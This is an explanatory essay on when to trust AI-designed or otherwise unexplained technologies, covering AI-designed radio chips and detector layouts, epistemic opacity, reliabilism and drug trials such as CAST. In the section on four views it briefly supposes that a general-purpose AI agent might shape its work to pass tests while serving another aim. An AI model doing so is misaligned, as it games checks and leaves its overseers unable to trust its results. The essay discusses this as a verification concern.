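# Trusting technologies that humans cannot fully explain: what verification requires and how long it takes

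## What it means for a technology to work without a full explanation

A technology works without a full explanation when tests show that it does its job but nobody can fully explain why. Medicine and engineering have long used such technologies, often because people discovered a useful effect before they had a theory to explain it. AI systems are making this more common. They search through far more candidate drugs, materials, circuits, algorithms and proofs than a person could, and their results may not resemble anything a person would have tried. Anyone who wants to use such a result has to decide what kind of evidence to require, and how much.

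### The Princeton wireless chips

In December 2024 Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton University and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras published an AI method for designing radio-frequency chips, the parts of a phone, car radar or satellite link that send and receive signals. Engineers usually build these circuits from familiar components, then simulate and adjust them for months. *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how the new method designs circuits without those components. The researchers represented a patch of chip as a grid of on-off pixels, from 10 by 10 up to 25 by 25. For each size they trained a neural network to predict, from the pattern alone, how the patch would scatter and radiate radio waves. A search program then generated 4,000 random patterns, used the network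 to predict the properties of each, kept the ones closest to the target, altered those at random to make 4,000 more, and repeated the process. Designing a patch 300 micrometres wide took about six minutes, while traditional methods would have needed 21 days.

The group had a handful of the designs manufactured, and the finished chips performed much as the networks had predicted. The layouts baffled the people who had commissioned them. Sengupta later wrote in *IEEE Spectrum* that one amplifier "looked more like an arbitrary pattern or perhaps a QR code" (quoted in Toohey, 2026, *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*). By Sengupta's account, the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. This is the laboratory head's own assessment, but other laboratories can repeat the measurements. Sengupta now leads a $10 million government and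 industry project to automate such design, according to Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025).

Maxwell's equations govern the fields in a QR-code layout just as they do in a neat spiral, and a simulator can compute the outcome for either. But the engineers lack a short explanation, in terms they already use, of why this arrangement of metal works so well and what would happen if part of it changed.

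### Three things that may lack an explanation

Someone who calls a design unexplained may mean that nobody knows how the AI found it, how the finished product works, or why it should stay safe outside the tested conditions. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

A design method can be easy to understand even when its developers cannot explain why the resulting designs work. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes a method that doctoral student Vinay Chenna developed with engineer Hossein Hashemi at the University of Southern California. The program starts from a simple shape, such as a spiral, spread over as many as seven layers of metal. It flips a pixel at random, adding or removing metal, then runs a full simulation and keeps the change only if the circuit performs better. It uses no neural network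 or training data. A commercial foundry has made the resulting chips, including a power amplifier with an efficiency above 30 percent. Yet Chenna says that "we do not have any explanation for why these geometries work", and Hashemi, who has worked in the field for nearly 30 years, says the same.

People can also understand a result without understanding how an AI system arrived at it. In a project on knots that Google DeepMind ran with mathematicians, neural networks picked out patterns that suggested conjectures, and the mathematicians then proved theorems. Mo (2026) points out in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* that the networks' reasoning was opaque but the proofs settled the matter. Chip design has begun to produce similar cases. In *TACS-RF*, Nagulu (2026) used an AI coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, to design most of a transmitter for frequencies around 240 gigahertz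 with standard industry software. It is hard to say why the model made its design choices, but the circuit consists of textbook parts, including power drivers and an antenna. An engineer can follow how a 60-gigahertz oscillator yields its second harmonic at 120 gigahertz, which a frequency doubler then raises to 240.

Safety outside the tested conditions is a separate question, because a laboratory measurement covers only the frequencies, temperatures and power levels tested. An engineer who understands exactly how a filter works may still not know how its metal will age. Engineers can also gain some assurance about changed conditions without being able to explain the product. Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, describes circuits for light that an algorithm designed as irregular patterns of holes and ridges. The researchers built tolerance to manufacturing variation into the search, so the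 algorithm favoured shapes that still work when the factory makes a ridge slightly too wide. This assurance covers only the kinds of variation that the researchers thought to include.

### Epistemic opacity

The usual term for this condition is epistemic opacity, which the philosopher Paul Humphreys supplied while writing about computer simulations. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know at that time all the elements of the process that bear on whether its result is right.

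*Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) emphasises that opacity in this sense is a relation between a process and a person, so a system may be opaque to its user and much less so to its developer. Opacity also depends on the claim being made, since only elements that bear on the result count. Gruet puts the number of possible layouts for a single component in Chenna's work at 10 to the power of 324. Someone would have to know something about all of them to know that one is the best possible, but needs only the chip and a measuring instrument to know that it reaches 30 percent efficiency, because most of the search is irrelevant to that claim.

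Durán and Formanek, in *Grounds for trust* (2019), take the relevant elements to be the steps of a justification. On their account, a person can fail to know these steps either by lacking access to them or by being unable to survey them. A company that keeps its software secret denies outsiders access, and could end that opacity by publishing the software. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) sets such restrictions aside and concentrates on computations with more steps than a human can follow, which are equally opaque to every user. Neural networks are the standard example. Duede, in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), notes that a network remains opaque even though every one of its weights, which may number in the billions, can be inspected. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) observes that even designers with full access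 to the training process may not understand how the network learns.

People could come to understand some opaque technologies with more time and effort. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) describes an experiment in which Been Kim of Google DeepMind gave chess grandmasters puzzles based on concepts from the chess program AlphaZero. The grandmasters got better at the puzzles, and their commentary suggested they had grasped some of the ideas behind the program's moves, though it is difficult to tell how completely. Other technologies are beyond what a person can fully understand. Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque to a person X when it is "impossible, given the nature of X," for X to know all the relevant elements, a condition quoted in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026).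 More time does not help if the process has more steps than anyone could review in a lifetime.

In practice, these cases are hard to tell apart in advance. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees, and *Solving the Black Box Problem* predicts that better analytic techniques will reduce what is impossible to know but not eliminate it. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to wait for an explanation. Demanding one for the Princeton layouts would mean a year's delay if a year of study could explain them, but a permanent ban if no amount of study could.

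### Understanding and justified reliance

Someone understands a device when they know how its parts produce its behaviour well enough to say what would change if a part changed. They are justified in relying on it when they have good reasons to expect it to do what they need. An engineer may completely understand a textbook amplifier but have no good reason to trust a particular one that nobody has measured, since the factory may have made it badly. The Princeton group had measurements but lacked understanding. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise separates what AI adds to knowledge from what it adds to understanding, and thinks it fair to believe the next prediction of AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein structures, based on its past ones.

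The person who acts on a technology's output also needs to have the reasons for trusting it. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, discuss a rescue robot whose screen labels an object "door, 100%". A novice may treat the label as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will look again. Both use the same software, but only the second person has a dependable way of forming beliefs from it. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that a system is always reliable for a certain kind of user, and that most users will have to rely on certification by others.

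A strange origin need not disqualify a result. In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, how someone arrives at an idea, from the context of justification, how people establish whether it is right. Mo applies this distinction to AI, using the example of the chemist August Kekulé, who claimed to have found the structure of benzene in a dream. Chemists accepted the structure because of the evidence for it. By the same reasoning, people don't have to interpret a network's internal activity to accept its result if they can evaluate the evidence that supports it.

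The search for a design is less clearly separate from the test of it when both use the same tools. The Princeton program chose patterns that scored well with a neural network. Such a search will find good designs, but it will also find designs that the network overrates, so a high score from that network is weak evidence that a design is good. The justification for the claim came from measurements on manufactured chips, because the search had no influence over the measuring instruments. Mo adds that scientists accept one another's imperfect explanations partly because they can question their colleagues and punish dishonesty, and that neither safeguard works on an AI agent. Mo therefore wants AI systems to leave records of their work that humans can inspect, especially in fields without an equivalent of mathematical proof.

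### Terms for the evidence

A specification states exactly what a result must satisfy, and people check the result against it. An amplifier's specification might give a minimum gain over a band of frequencies, a maximum power draw and a temperature range. Checking against a specification cannot catch a fault that the specification doesn't cover. Verification, in the broad sense used here, is all the work of finding out whether a technology does what its makers claim, safely enough for its intended use. This includes asking whether the specification was the right one, although engineers often use the word only for checking a result against its specification.

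A track record is a count of a system's or product's successes and failures under stated conditions. The conditions matter because ten thousand hours of operation at room temperature are poor evidence of how long a part will last under the bonnet of a car. A list of successes without the number of attempts is not a track record. For AI designs, it must also be clear whether the record covers how many of a method's designs worked when built or how one particular design has performed in service, since one record may be long while the other is very short.

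Exposure is the amount of use that somebody has observed, in hours, miles, patients or trials. Latency is the delay between use and the appearance of a harm. Money can buy exposure quickly because many units can run at once. For example, 1,000 chips running simultaneously for 1,000 hours give a million chip-hours in about six weeks. But each chip has run for only those six weeks, so if a metal track in the design tends to crack after three years, the test will not reveal it. A program that produces a layout in six minutes shortens the design stage but does not shorten this delay.

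### Four views on when to act

People who agree on these terms still disagree about what evidence is enough to justify using a technology. Some hold that explanation must come first. According to Newsroom America, Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists cannot understand and calls such solutions unacceptable because the whole goal of physics is to understand. AI has already proposed a design for gravitational-wave detectors that, according to Spektrum's *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht*, works for reasons nobody understands. Krenn's argument depends on the aim of physics, so a chip maker with other aims would need a different reason to require an explanation, presumably safety.

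Others think that a good record is enough. They can appeal to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can explain the process. Another group gives little weight to the designer's record and would have people check each result against a specification. In mathematics, they can use a proof checker, a small program that confirms mechanically that every step of a formal proof follows, even when no person has read the whole proof. The most suspicious view is that a designer, human or AI, may shape its work to pass the tests while serving another aim, so testing alone cannot justify trusting a product when there is no reason to trust its designer. This worry hardly applies to Chenna's pixel-flipping program, which only keeps changes that improve a score, but it is harder to dismiss for a general-purpose agent that designs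 a whole transmitter.

All four views address when, for which use and at what risk someone may act on a result that nobody can fully explain. The use and the risk matter because the same chip can go into very different products. An amplifier failure in a phone drops a call, while the same failure in a car's radar may mean the car does not detect a pedestrian. Schmidt and Blatt argue that whether a process gives correct results often enough to be called reliable depends on the moral stakes, so a test programme that suffices for the phone may fall well short for the car.

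## The view that explanation must come before use

A test shows how a technology behaves under the test conditions, but users will eventually meet other conditions. People who want an explanation before anyone relies on a technology argue that, without one, nobody has good grounds for predicting how it will behave under those other conditions.

### What an explanation adds to a test result

Suppose a car maker wants to put one of the unexplained amplifiers into a radar. Engineers who knew which features of the metal pattern produce the amplification could work out which manufacturing defects would ruin the amplifier, and inspect for those. They could estimate how the amplifier would behave at temperatures colder than any tested. If radars began to fail on the road, they would know where to look, and they might be able to correct one feature instead of running the search again and testing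 a new pattern.

An explanation also gives outsiders something to check. If the designers say that a certain loop of metal cancels an unwanted signal, an engineer at another company can calculate whether a loop of that size would cancel it. With only the pattern and the test results, that engineer can do little more than repeat the tests. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From AI for Science to Agentic Science*, expect that journals may similarly ask for full records of the reasoning, code and use of tools when AI agents do research. Such records would help others find mistakes in the procedure, even if the records do not explain the design.

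Knowing why a part fails can also shorten the wait for slow failures, which testing more units at once cannot do. In a chip, the electric current gradually pushes metal atoms along the tracks until a track breaks. Heat speeds this up in a predictable way, so engineers bake chips in an oven and convert the result to normal use. The chip ages faster in the oven by a factor of

exp[(E/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

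where E is the energy an atom needs to move, k is Boltzmann's constant and both temperatures are in kelvin. With a typical E of 0.7 electronvolts, a chip at 125°C ages about 78 times as fast as one at 55°C, so 1,000 hours in the oven stand for about nine years of use. The conversion works only for faults that heat accelerates in this way. A crack that grows a little each time the car cools overnight would not show up in a steadily hot oven, and engineers who do not know how the part fails cannot tell whether their nine years mean anything.

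### Krenn's and Creel's arguments

Mario Krenn's objection to unexplained solutions concerns the purpose of physics. Krenn calls a future full of such solutions the "dystopia of future science", according to Newsroom America's summary of an excerpt that *MIT Technology Review* published on 30 November 2026 from Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution*. Krenn does not think this outcome is inevitable, and hopes that new tools, perhaps AI tools, will break the solutions into manageable pieces. Krenn also does not want physicists to stop using computers to find the solutions. Hanks reported in *The Debrief* that Krenn said machines can now discover "super-human solutions in science" and that humans' task is to understand what the machine has done.

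The philosopher Kathleen Creel argued in 2020 that scientists who cannot see into a computation are worse at detecting artefacts, which are results that come from the method rather than the world. This is a reason to want explanation even for a company that only wants a working product. It also led Creel to reject the proposal that scientists should treat opaque systems simply as instruments that work. Full transparency is often impossible, so Creel asked for the kind that a given task needs: knowledge of the algorithm, of the code that carries it out, or of how that code ran on particular hardware and data.

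If Creel is right, part of the justification for a result has to come from knowing how the process produced it, which reliabilists deny. The two sides disagree most sharply about errors that a good track record would not reveal. For example, an artefact can recur in every test that uses the same method, so the track record looks excellent despite the error.

### Gravitational-wave detectors designed by computer

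Krenn's own research includes one of the best-documented attempts to explain a computer's designs after the fact. Gravitational waves are ripples in space-time from events such as the merger of two black holes. The LIGO observatory in the United States detects them by splitting a laser beam and sending the halves down two four-kilometre arms. A passing wave changes the arms' lengths by different amounts, which alters the light where the beams meet again. Physicists worked out this arrangement of lasers and mirrors over decades. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, used a program to search for better arrangements, and *Physical Review X* published the work in April 2025.

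The program, Urania, starts from a grid of cells, each with a beam splitter surrounded by mirrors. It can adjust how much light each mirror lets through, the distances between parts, the power of the lasers and other properties. A five-by-five grid has as many as 463 of these adjustable numbers. A mirror that lets all the light through is effectively absent, so Urania can turn one layout into a completely different one by changing the numbers gradually.

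Urania ran 1,000 searches in parallel. Each started from a random layout or a promising earlier one, calculated its sensitivity at 100 frequencies with an established physics simulator, and adjusted the layout's parameters to improve it. The searches penalized designs whose light would damage the mirrors or overload the detectors. Other routines removed parts that made no difference. The whole project took about 1.5 million processor-hours.

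The researchers compared the results with Voyager, a planned successor to the present LIGO detectors. They first tuned more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each target, so any remaining advantage had to come from the new layout. More than 50 designs beat the tuned Voyager. The table gives the largest calculated gain in sensitivity for each target.

| Target | Frequencies (Hz) | Gain over tuned Voyager | Gain over original Voyager |
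|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose detector | 20–5,000 | 4.2 times | 6.8 times |
| Mergers of the earliest black holes | 10–30 | 2.2 times | 9.5 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 | 4.0 times | 5.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 | 5.3 times | 9.0 times |

These are the gains at the best frequency. Averaged over the band, the best neutron-star design is 4.1 times as sensitive as the tuned Voyager. A detector that can detect events 4.1 times as far away covers 4.1 × 4.1 × 4.1 times the volume, so Krenn and colleagues calculate almost 69 times as many observable events. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, a web page from Adhikari's group, gives an increase of about 50 times.

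All of these numbers come from simulation, and nobody has built any of the detectors. According to Space.com's *AI designs 50 gravitational wave detectors that could outperform human-made ones*, a few could become upgrades to existing observatories after successful testing. Caltech Experimental Gravity lists several effects that the search did not model, including thermal motion in the mirror suspensions and noise from the mirror alignment systems, and says that adding them might change which layouts are best. Some beam splitters would need a reflectivity correct to about 0.1 percent, while others could be off by 10 percent without much effect.

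### What the physicists understood

Krenn and colleagues studied several of the best designs and published detailed accounts of three, so Spektrum's statement that nobody grasps why the AI's solution works is too strong. They also found that most of the designs they studied feed each arm with its own laser and put the beam splitter where the arms meet, whereas LIGO sends one laser to a central beam splitter that feeds both arms. The response to a gravitational wave is the same, but the lasers can be weaker. The general-purpose design uses two 36-watt lasers, while Voyager uses one 152-watt laser.

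The general-purpose design resembled an existing proposal for cancelling the noise caused by light pushing on the mirrors. The supernova design was less familiar. It contains a small cavity between two mirrors that weigh only 10 grams each, light enough for the laser to move them noticeably, and the physicists concluded that this movement acts as a spring that amplifies the signal. To test this, they reran the simulation with infinitely heavy mirrors, which light cannot move. The comparison showed that light pressure amplifies the signal about a thousandfold and the noise only slightly.

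The neutron-star design was the hardest of the three to understand. The researchers gave up half its sensitivity to get a layout simple enough to analyse. Most of the other designs have no published explanation of this kind. Hanks reported in 2025 that many of the tricks in the collection were still baffling.

This partial understanding had practical uses. The simplified layouts with very short cavities had unacceptable thermal noise, which comes from the random motion of atoms in the mirror coatings. The physicists knew that a longer cavity allows a wider beam, which reduces this noise, so they raised the minimum cavity length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimised the layouts again. They also saw that two separate lasers would have to stay in step with a precision that may be beyond current technology, and proposed splitting the light of a single laser instead. A calculation had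 revealed the thermal noise, so finding the problem did not require an explanation, but having one made the problem much easier to fix.

The project also produced a clear example of the artefacts that worry Creel. When the program calculated sensitivity at fewer than 100 frequencies, it found designs with very narrow peaks of sensitivity exactly at the frequencies under test. Repeating the same test would not have exposed the fault. The researchers could diagnose it because they knew how the program scored a design, even though they did not yet understand the designs. Knowing how designs are scored may become harder. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) replace much of the simulation with neural networks to reduce the computation such searches need, and this makes the scoring opaque as well.

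### Teaching people what a network has learned

A trained neural network is harder to take apart than a detector, whose parts a physicist can remove one at a time, so Been Kim has tried instead to teach people some of what a network has learned. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes the main experiment, which involved chess grandmasters. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so it may have picked up ideas that no human teacher has. The network represents each chess position as a long list of numbers, and the researchers looked for patterns in those numbers that corresponded to ways of playing. They kept the patterns that another network could learn from examples and that seemed to be missing from human games, and for each one they selected positions to serve as puzzles.

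Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 percent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42 and 38 to 44. Nobody explained the concepts to them in words. Kim drew on the "zone of proximal development", a term from educational psychology for what a learner can do with help but not yet alone.

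The result is encouraging but slight. Each player worked through only 36 to 48 puzzles, so the smallest improvement amounts to about one more correct answer. Comparing scores before and after a lesson also cannot separate learning the concept from getting used to this type of puzzle. Schut and colleagues describe one lesson that failed, and in the version published in the journal *PNAS*, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) call the human study preliminary and small. The researchers had also chosen concepts that seemed teachable, so the experiment shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but not how many they can learn.

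Other research suggests that the teachable part may be limited. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) looked for familiar ideas, such as control of the centre of the board, in a different network that plays at grandmaster level. The early layers represented these ideas with up to 85 percent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's playing strength, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent.

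The evidence from Go is also disputed. Players have been able to study with superhuman programs since 2017, and Shin and colleagues (2023) concluded that human play had improved as a result. A competitive player who blogs as TuesdayBornWhale argues in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (2025) that the same data show a minimal effect on how well people play.

Science may be even harder than chess because, as Newsroom America notes, it has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists would probably not be satisfied with a method they could not fully explain to their peers. A safety inspector who has to approve a technology also needs more than the grandmasters gained. A player who picks AlphaZero's move more often has learned to anticipate the program in positions like those in the lesson, but an inspector has to know when the system will get things wrong.

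### When an explanation is wrong or incomplete

The main difficulty for the explain-first view is that people can find a false explanation convincing. Researchers call an explanation of a neural network unfaithful if it does not match what the network computes. For example, a program might highlight the part of an X-ray that supposedly led a network to diagnose pneumonia. A doctor may approve because the highlighted area is where a doctor would look, but this does not show that the network used that area. One check is to scramble everything the network has learned and run the highlighting program again. If the highlights hardly change, they did not depend on what the network had learned. Schut and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanation methods failed tests of their accuracy.

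Plausible explanations were proving wrong before AI. In the CAST trial, drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats were expected to prevent deaths but caused more of them. Explanations can also be wrong when the physics is well understood and experts are explaining their own work. Krenn and colleagues attribute the general-purpose detector's advantage to the cancellation of noise from light pressure, with help from a weak spring effect. Caltech Experimental Gravity instead says that the layout offsets the way the arms delay light of different frequencies, which widens the range of signals the detector can pick up. Both accounts sound plausible and may be partly true, but an engineer would protect different parts of the machine depending on which one was right. The paper's account is better supported, because its calculations show the noise cancellation directly and most of the improvement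 is at low frequencies, where that noise matters most.

An accurate explanation can still leave a lot out. The explanation of the neutron-star detector covers the simplified layout, so it omits whatever made the original twice as sensitive.

Defenders of explanation can accept all of this and reply that a partial explanation is still useful if it makes predictions that could turn out to be false. The explanation of the supernova detector makes such a prediction. If light pressure on the small mirrors amplifies the signal, then heavier mirrors should weaken the effect. Physicists could test this on a tabletop before anyone spent money on a full-sized instrument. A failed prediction would show them that they had misunderstood the design, which an explanation that fits any result could not do.

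This reply is persuasive, but it weakens the original demand. If people trust an explanation because its predictions succeed, they still have to run the tests, and the explanation mainly helps them choose which ones. That help is most valuable where direct testing is weakest, as with faults that take years to appear or conditions too rare or dangerous to reproduce, and less valuable where people can easily measure the property that matters, as with the efficiency of a phone amplifier.

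A strict rule would also sacrifice performance. If observatories could build only designs that physicists had explained, they would have to choose the simplified neutron-star detector over the original. The simplified version has half the sensitivity, so it would cover about an eighth of the volume of space, and the calculated gain over Voyager would fall from almost 69 times to about nine.

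## The view that a good record of results is enough

Someone who thinks a good record is enough would build the original neutron-star detector, with its full sensitivity, instead of the simplified one, if enough of the program's layouts had worked when people built them. They would do this even if the explanation came later or never. A philosophical theory of justification supports this choice, and doctors have made similar choices since at least the 1840s.

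### Reliabilism

The philosopher Alvin Goldman set out reliabilism in his 1979 essay "What Is Justified Belief?" Goldman counted a process as reliable if a high proportion of the beliefs it produces are true. On this theory, people were justified in trusting their eyes long before anyone understood the retina.

*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) retells an example from the philosopher Richard Feldman. A novice and an expert bird-watcher both correctly identify a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing, while the expert recognises the bird but could not say exactly how. A reliabilist holds that only the expert's belief is justified. Smart and colleagues compare the expert to a neural network that has learned to classify birds from millions of pictures. They argue that most people who rely on machine learning are reliabilists without realising it.

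Two programs with the same record can differ in how likely they are to be right next time. Suppose each has answered ten yes-or-no questions correctly, but one has a 95 percent chance of being right on any question, while the other guesses at random and has only a 50 percent chance. Ten lucky guesses in a row are rare, with a chance of one in 1,024. But if somebody tried 1,000 guessing programs and showed only the best one, a perfect score would be no surprise. The winner of an AI search through thousands of candidates may likewise owe its record to luck.

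Reliabilism also has a difficulty that Earl Conee and Feldman named the generality problem in 1998. Every belief comes from a process that people can describe in several ways. They could describe the process that produced the Princeton amplifier as AI design, as one search program, or as that program working on one size of patch. Each description has its own success rate, and philosophers have not agreed on a rule for choosing between descriptions. A manufacturer could pick the one with the highest success rate. A narrow description is usually more informative, but a new type of product may have almost no predecessors that fit one.

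### Durán's computational reliabilism

Juan Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, has tried to work out what would show that an algorithm is reliable. His theory, computational reliabilism, which he explains in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, does not start by assuming that machine learning is a reliable way to form beliefs, so people have to establish reliability for each system.

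Durán uses the term "reliability indicators" for the methods, measurements, skills and scientific practices that give people reason to trust an algorithm. An algorithm is reliable if it tends to give right results over the range of cases it is meant for. In Durán's account, if the indicators support the claim that an algorithm is reliable, a person is justified in believing its output, even if nobody can trace how the algorithm arrived at it. Durán compares this to trusting a microscope. Its makers used the laws of optics, its users know what they are looking at, and other scientists can accept or reject the users' reports.

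An early version of the theory, which Durán developed with Nico Formanek, had four indicators: checks against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether a result depends on a quirk of the model, a history of successes and failures, and expert judgement. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) sorts a larger set of indicators into three types.

- **Technical performance** covers error rates, tests on unfamiliar data, and the past record of the methods used. Failures count as well. Durán cites the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose poorly tested software gave patients overdoses.
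- **Scientific practice** covers whether the algorithm makes use of established concepts and theories, and whether people with the right expertise helped to build it.
- **Social construction of reliability** covers what happens when the results reach other people, who debate them, try to repeat them and run further tests, including clinical trials.

Durán argues that good technical performance is necessary but not sufficient, and illustrates this with a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, and the network scored 0.954 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggested that it had originally found a real difference between the two sets of pictures. But that difference may have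 had nothing to do with crime. Another network that Durán mentions distinguished wolves from huskies partly by the snow in the background. Wu and Zhang's network was not based on any theory of what makes someone a criminal, and Durán concludes that nobody is justified in believing its classifications, however accurate they look.

This is a sensible conclusion, but it makes the theory closer to the explain-first view than it seems. Asking whether an algorithm fits established science brings in some of the understanding that reliabilists said people could do without. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, even add transparency to the list of indicators. They call it necessary in one place but say elsewhere that their theory does not require it. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, ask them to clarify this. Durán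 also admits to having no rule for weighting the indicators, so two careful people could apply them to the same system and disagree.

### Applying the indicators

Durán's main example is baricitinib, an arthritis drug. In early 2020 a team led by Peter Richardson used software from the company BenevolentAI to look for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19. The software searched a network of known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs, and picked out baricitinib, which reduces inflammation and blocks a protein that may help the virus enter cells. The search method had worked well elsewhere, and the network contained much established biology, so the first two types of indicator were favourable. Then other scientists objected that the drug could weaken the body's defences against viruses. Richardson's team largely accepted this concern for some patients, and research continued.

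Randomised trials settled the main question, whether baricitinib reduced deaths. In the largest, the British RECOVERY trial, 12 percent of hospitalised patients who received the drug died within 28 days, compared with 14 percent of those who received usual care alone. Before the trials, the indicators gave doctors good reason to test the drug, but not to give it to everyone.

Baricitinib was an existing drug that the AI system selected, whereas an AI system designed the Princeton amplifier. The same indicators give mixed results for the amplifier. On technical performance, the manufactured chips behaved much as the neural networks had predicted, although a handful of chips is a short record. The case is strong on scientific practice, because engineers can compare any prediction with a simulation based on Maxwell's equations. The social evidence is the weakest, because the claim that the prototypes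 beat the best silicon circuits comes from the head of the laboratory.

This evidence gives an engineer good reason to believe that the program's next pattern will amplify roughly as predicted on a test bench, but less reason to believe that it will beat every competitor. None of it bears on whether the chip will still work after ten winters in a car.

### Medicines that worked before anyone could explain them

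General anaesthesia became widely known after 16 October 1846, when the dentist William Morton gave ether to a surgical patient in Boston. Surgeons in Europe were using ether within months. Scientists still disagree about exactly how anaesthetics cause unconsciousness.

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899. In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain, fever and inflammation. By then, doctors had prescribed it for 72 years without knowing this.

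The Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that lithium calmed patients with mania. Cade had been looking for a toxin in the patients' urine and chose a lithium compound for the experiments because it dissolved easily. The toxin theory was never confirmed, but lithium became a standard treatment for bipolar disorder, though why it works remains uncertain. It is poisonous in slightly larger doses, and one of Cade's first patients died of it. Doctors later made the treatment safer by measuring lithium levels in patients' blood, which they could do without understanding how it affects mood.

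In 2019, Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued against requiring medical AI to be explainable, citing aspirin and lithium, which doctors prescribed for decades without knowing how they worked. London accepts that we can reasonably expect explanations from a structural engineer, who knows nearly all the causes that make a bridge stand or fall. Medicine is different because its theories of disease are incomplete and often wrong. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although researchers had a reason to think that each would work. Surgeons once removed as much breast tissue as possible from cancer patients on the theory that this would prevent the cancer from returning, until trials showed that less drastic surgery worked as well. London argues that in medicine, a careful test of whether a treatment works is therefore more trustworthy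 than an account of why it should, and that choosing a less accurate system because people can understand it would lead to more deaths.

London argues that people should use even an accurate program only for the exact task on which it has been tested, compare it with existing care in trials, and keep checking it afterwards. One well-known network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true because hospitals sent those with asthma straight to intensive care. A doctor could use the prediction to estimate which patients were likely to die under existing care. Deciding who could safely go home is a different task, and using the prediction for it might kill someone.

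The argument is strong for drugs but applies less fully to chips. Engineers understand the laws that govern a chip's electrical behaviour much better than doctors understand the causes of mania, so they can ask for more explanation without giving up as much. The older examples also support the argument less than they seem to. Surgeons could see that ether worked without a trial, because their patients stopped screaming. But many modern treatments are meant to prevent something that happens to only a few patients, months or years later, so doctors cannot tell whether they work just by watching.

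### The CAST trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested a treatment of this kind. After a heart attack, many people have extra, early heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. These beats are associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of death from heart problems. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, were good at suppressing them, so doctors reasoned that the drugs would save lives, although nobody had yet tested whether they did. Regulators had approved the drugs only for severe or life-threatening rhythm problems, but more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, according to Fleming and DeMets in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996).

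The trial began in 1987, and its researchers first gave patients the drugs to see whether their extra beats went away. By the end of March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 people, and one of the drugs had worked for 1,727 of them, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). Only these patients went on to the main part of the trial, which randomly assigned each of them to continue the drug or take a placebo.

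The researchers stopped the encainide and flecainide arms early because too many patients on the drugs were dying. According to the final totals in Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs and 26 of the 743 on placebo died over an average of ten months.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
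| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3 percent with treatment and 3.5 percent without it, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes the new design under which the trial continued with moricizine. The researchers stopped that part early too. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it.

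CAST should worry people who rely on track records as much as those who rely on explanations. The drugs had an excellent record of suppressing extra beats, but that record did not show whether patients survived. Fleming and DeMets call a measure like extra beats a surrogate end point, meaning a laboratory result or physical sign that stands in for what patients care about, such as staying alive. Even a surrogate closely linked to the disease can mislead, because the drug may also do harm by some other route. Their example is quinidine, another heart drug. After a year, 50 percent of patients who took it still had a normal rhythm, compared with 25 percent of those who did not, but 2.9 percent had died, compared with 0.8 percent.

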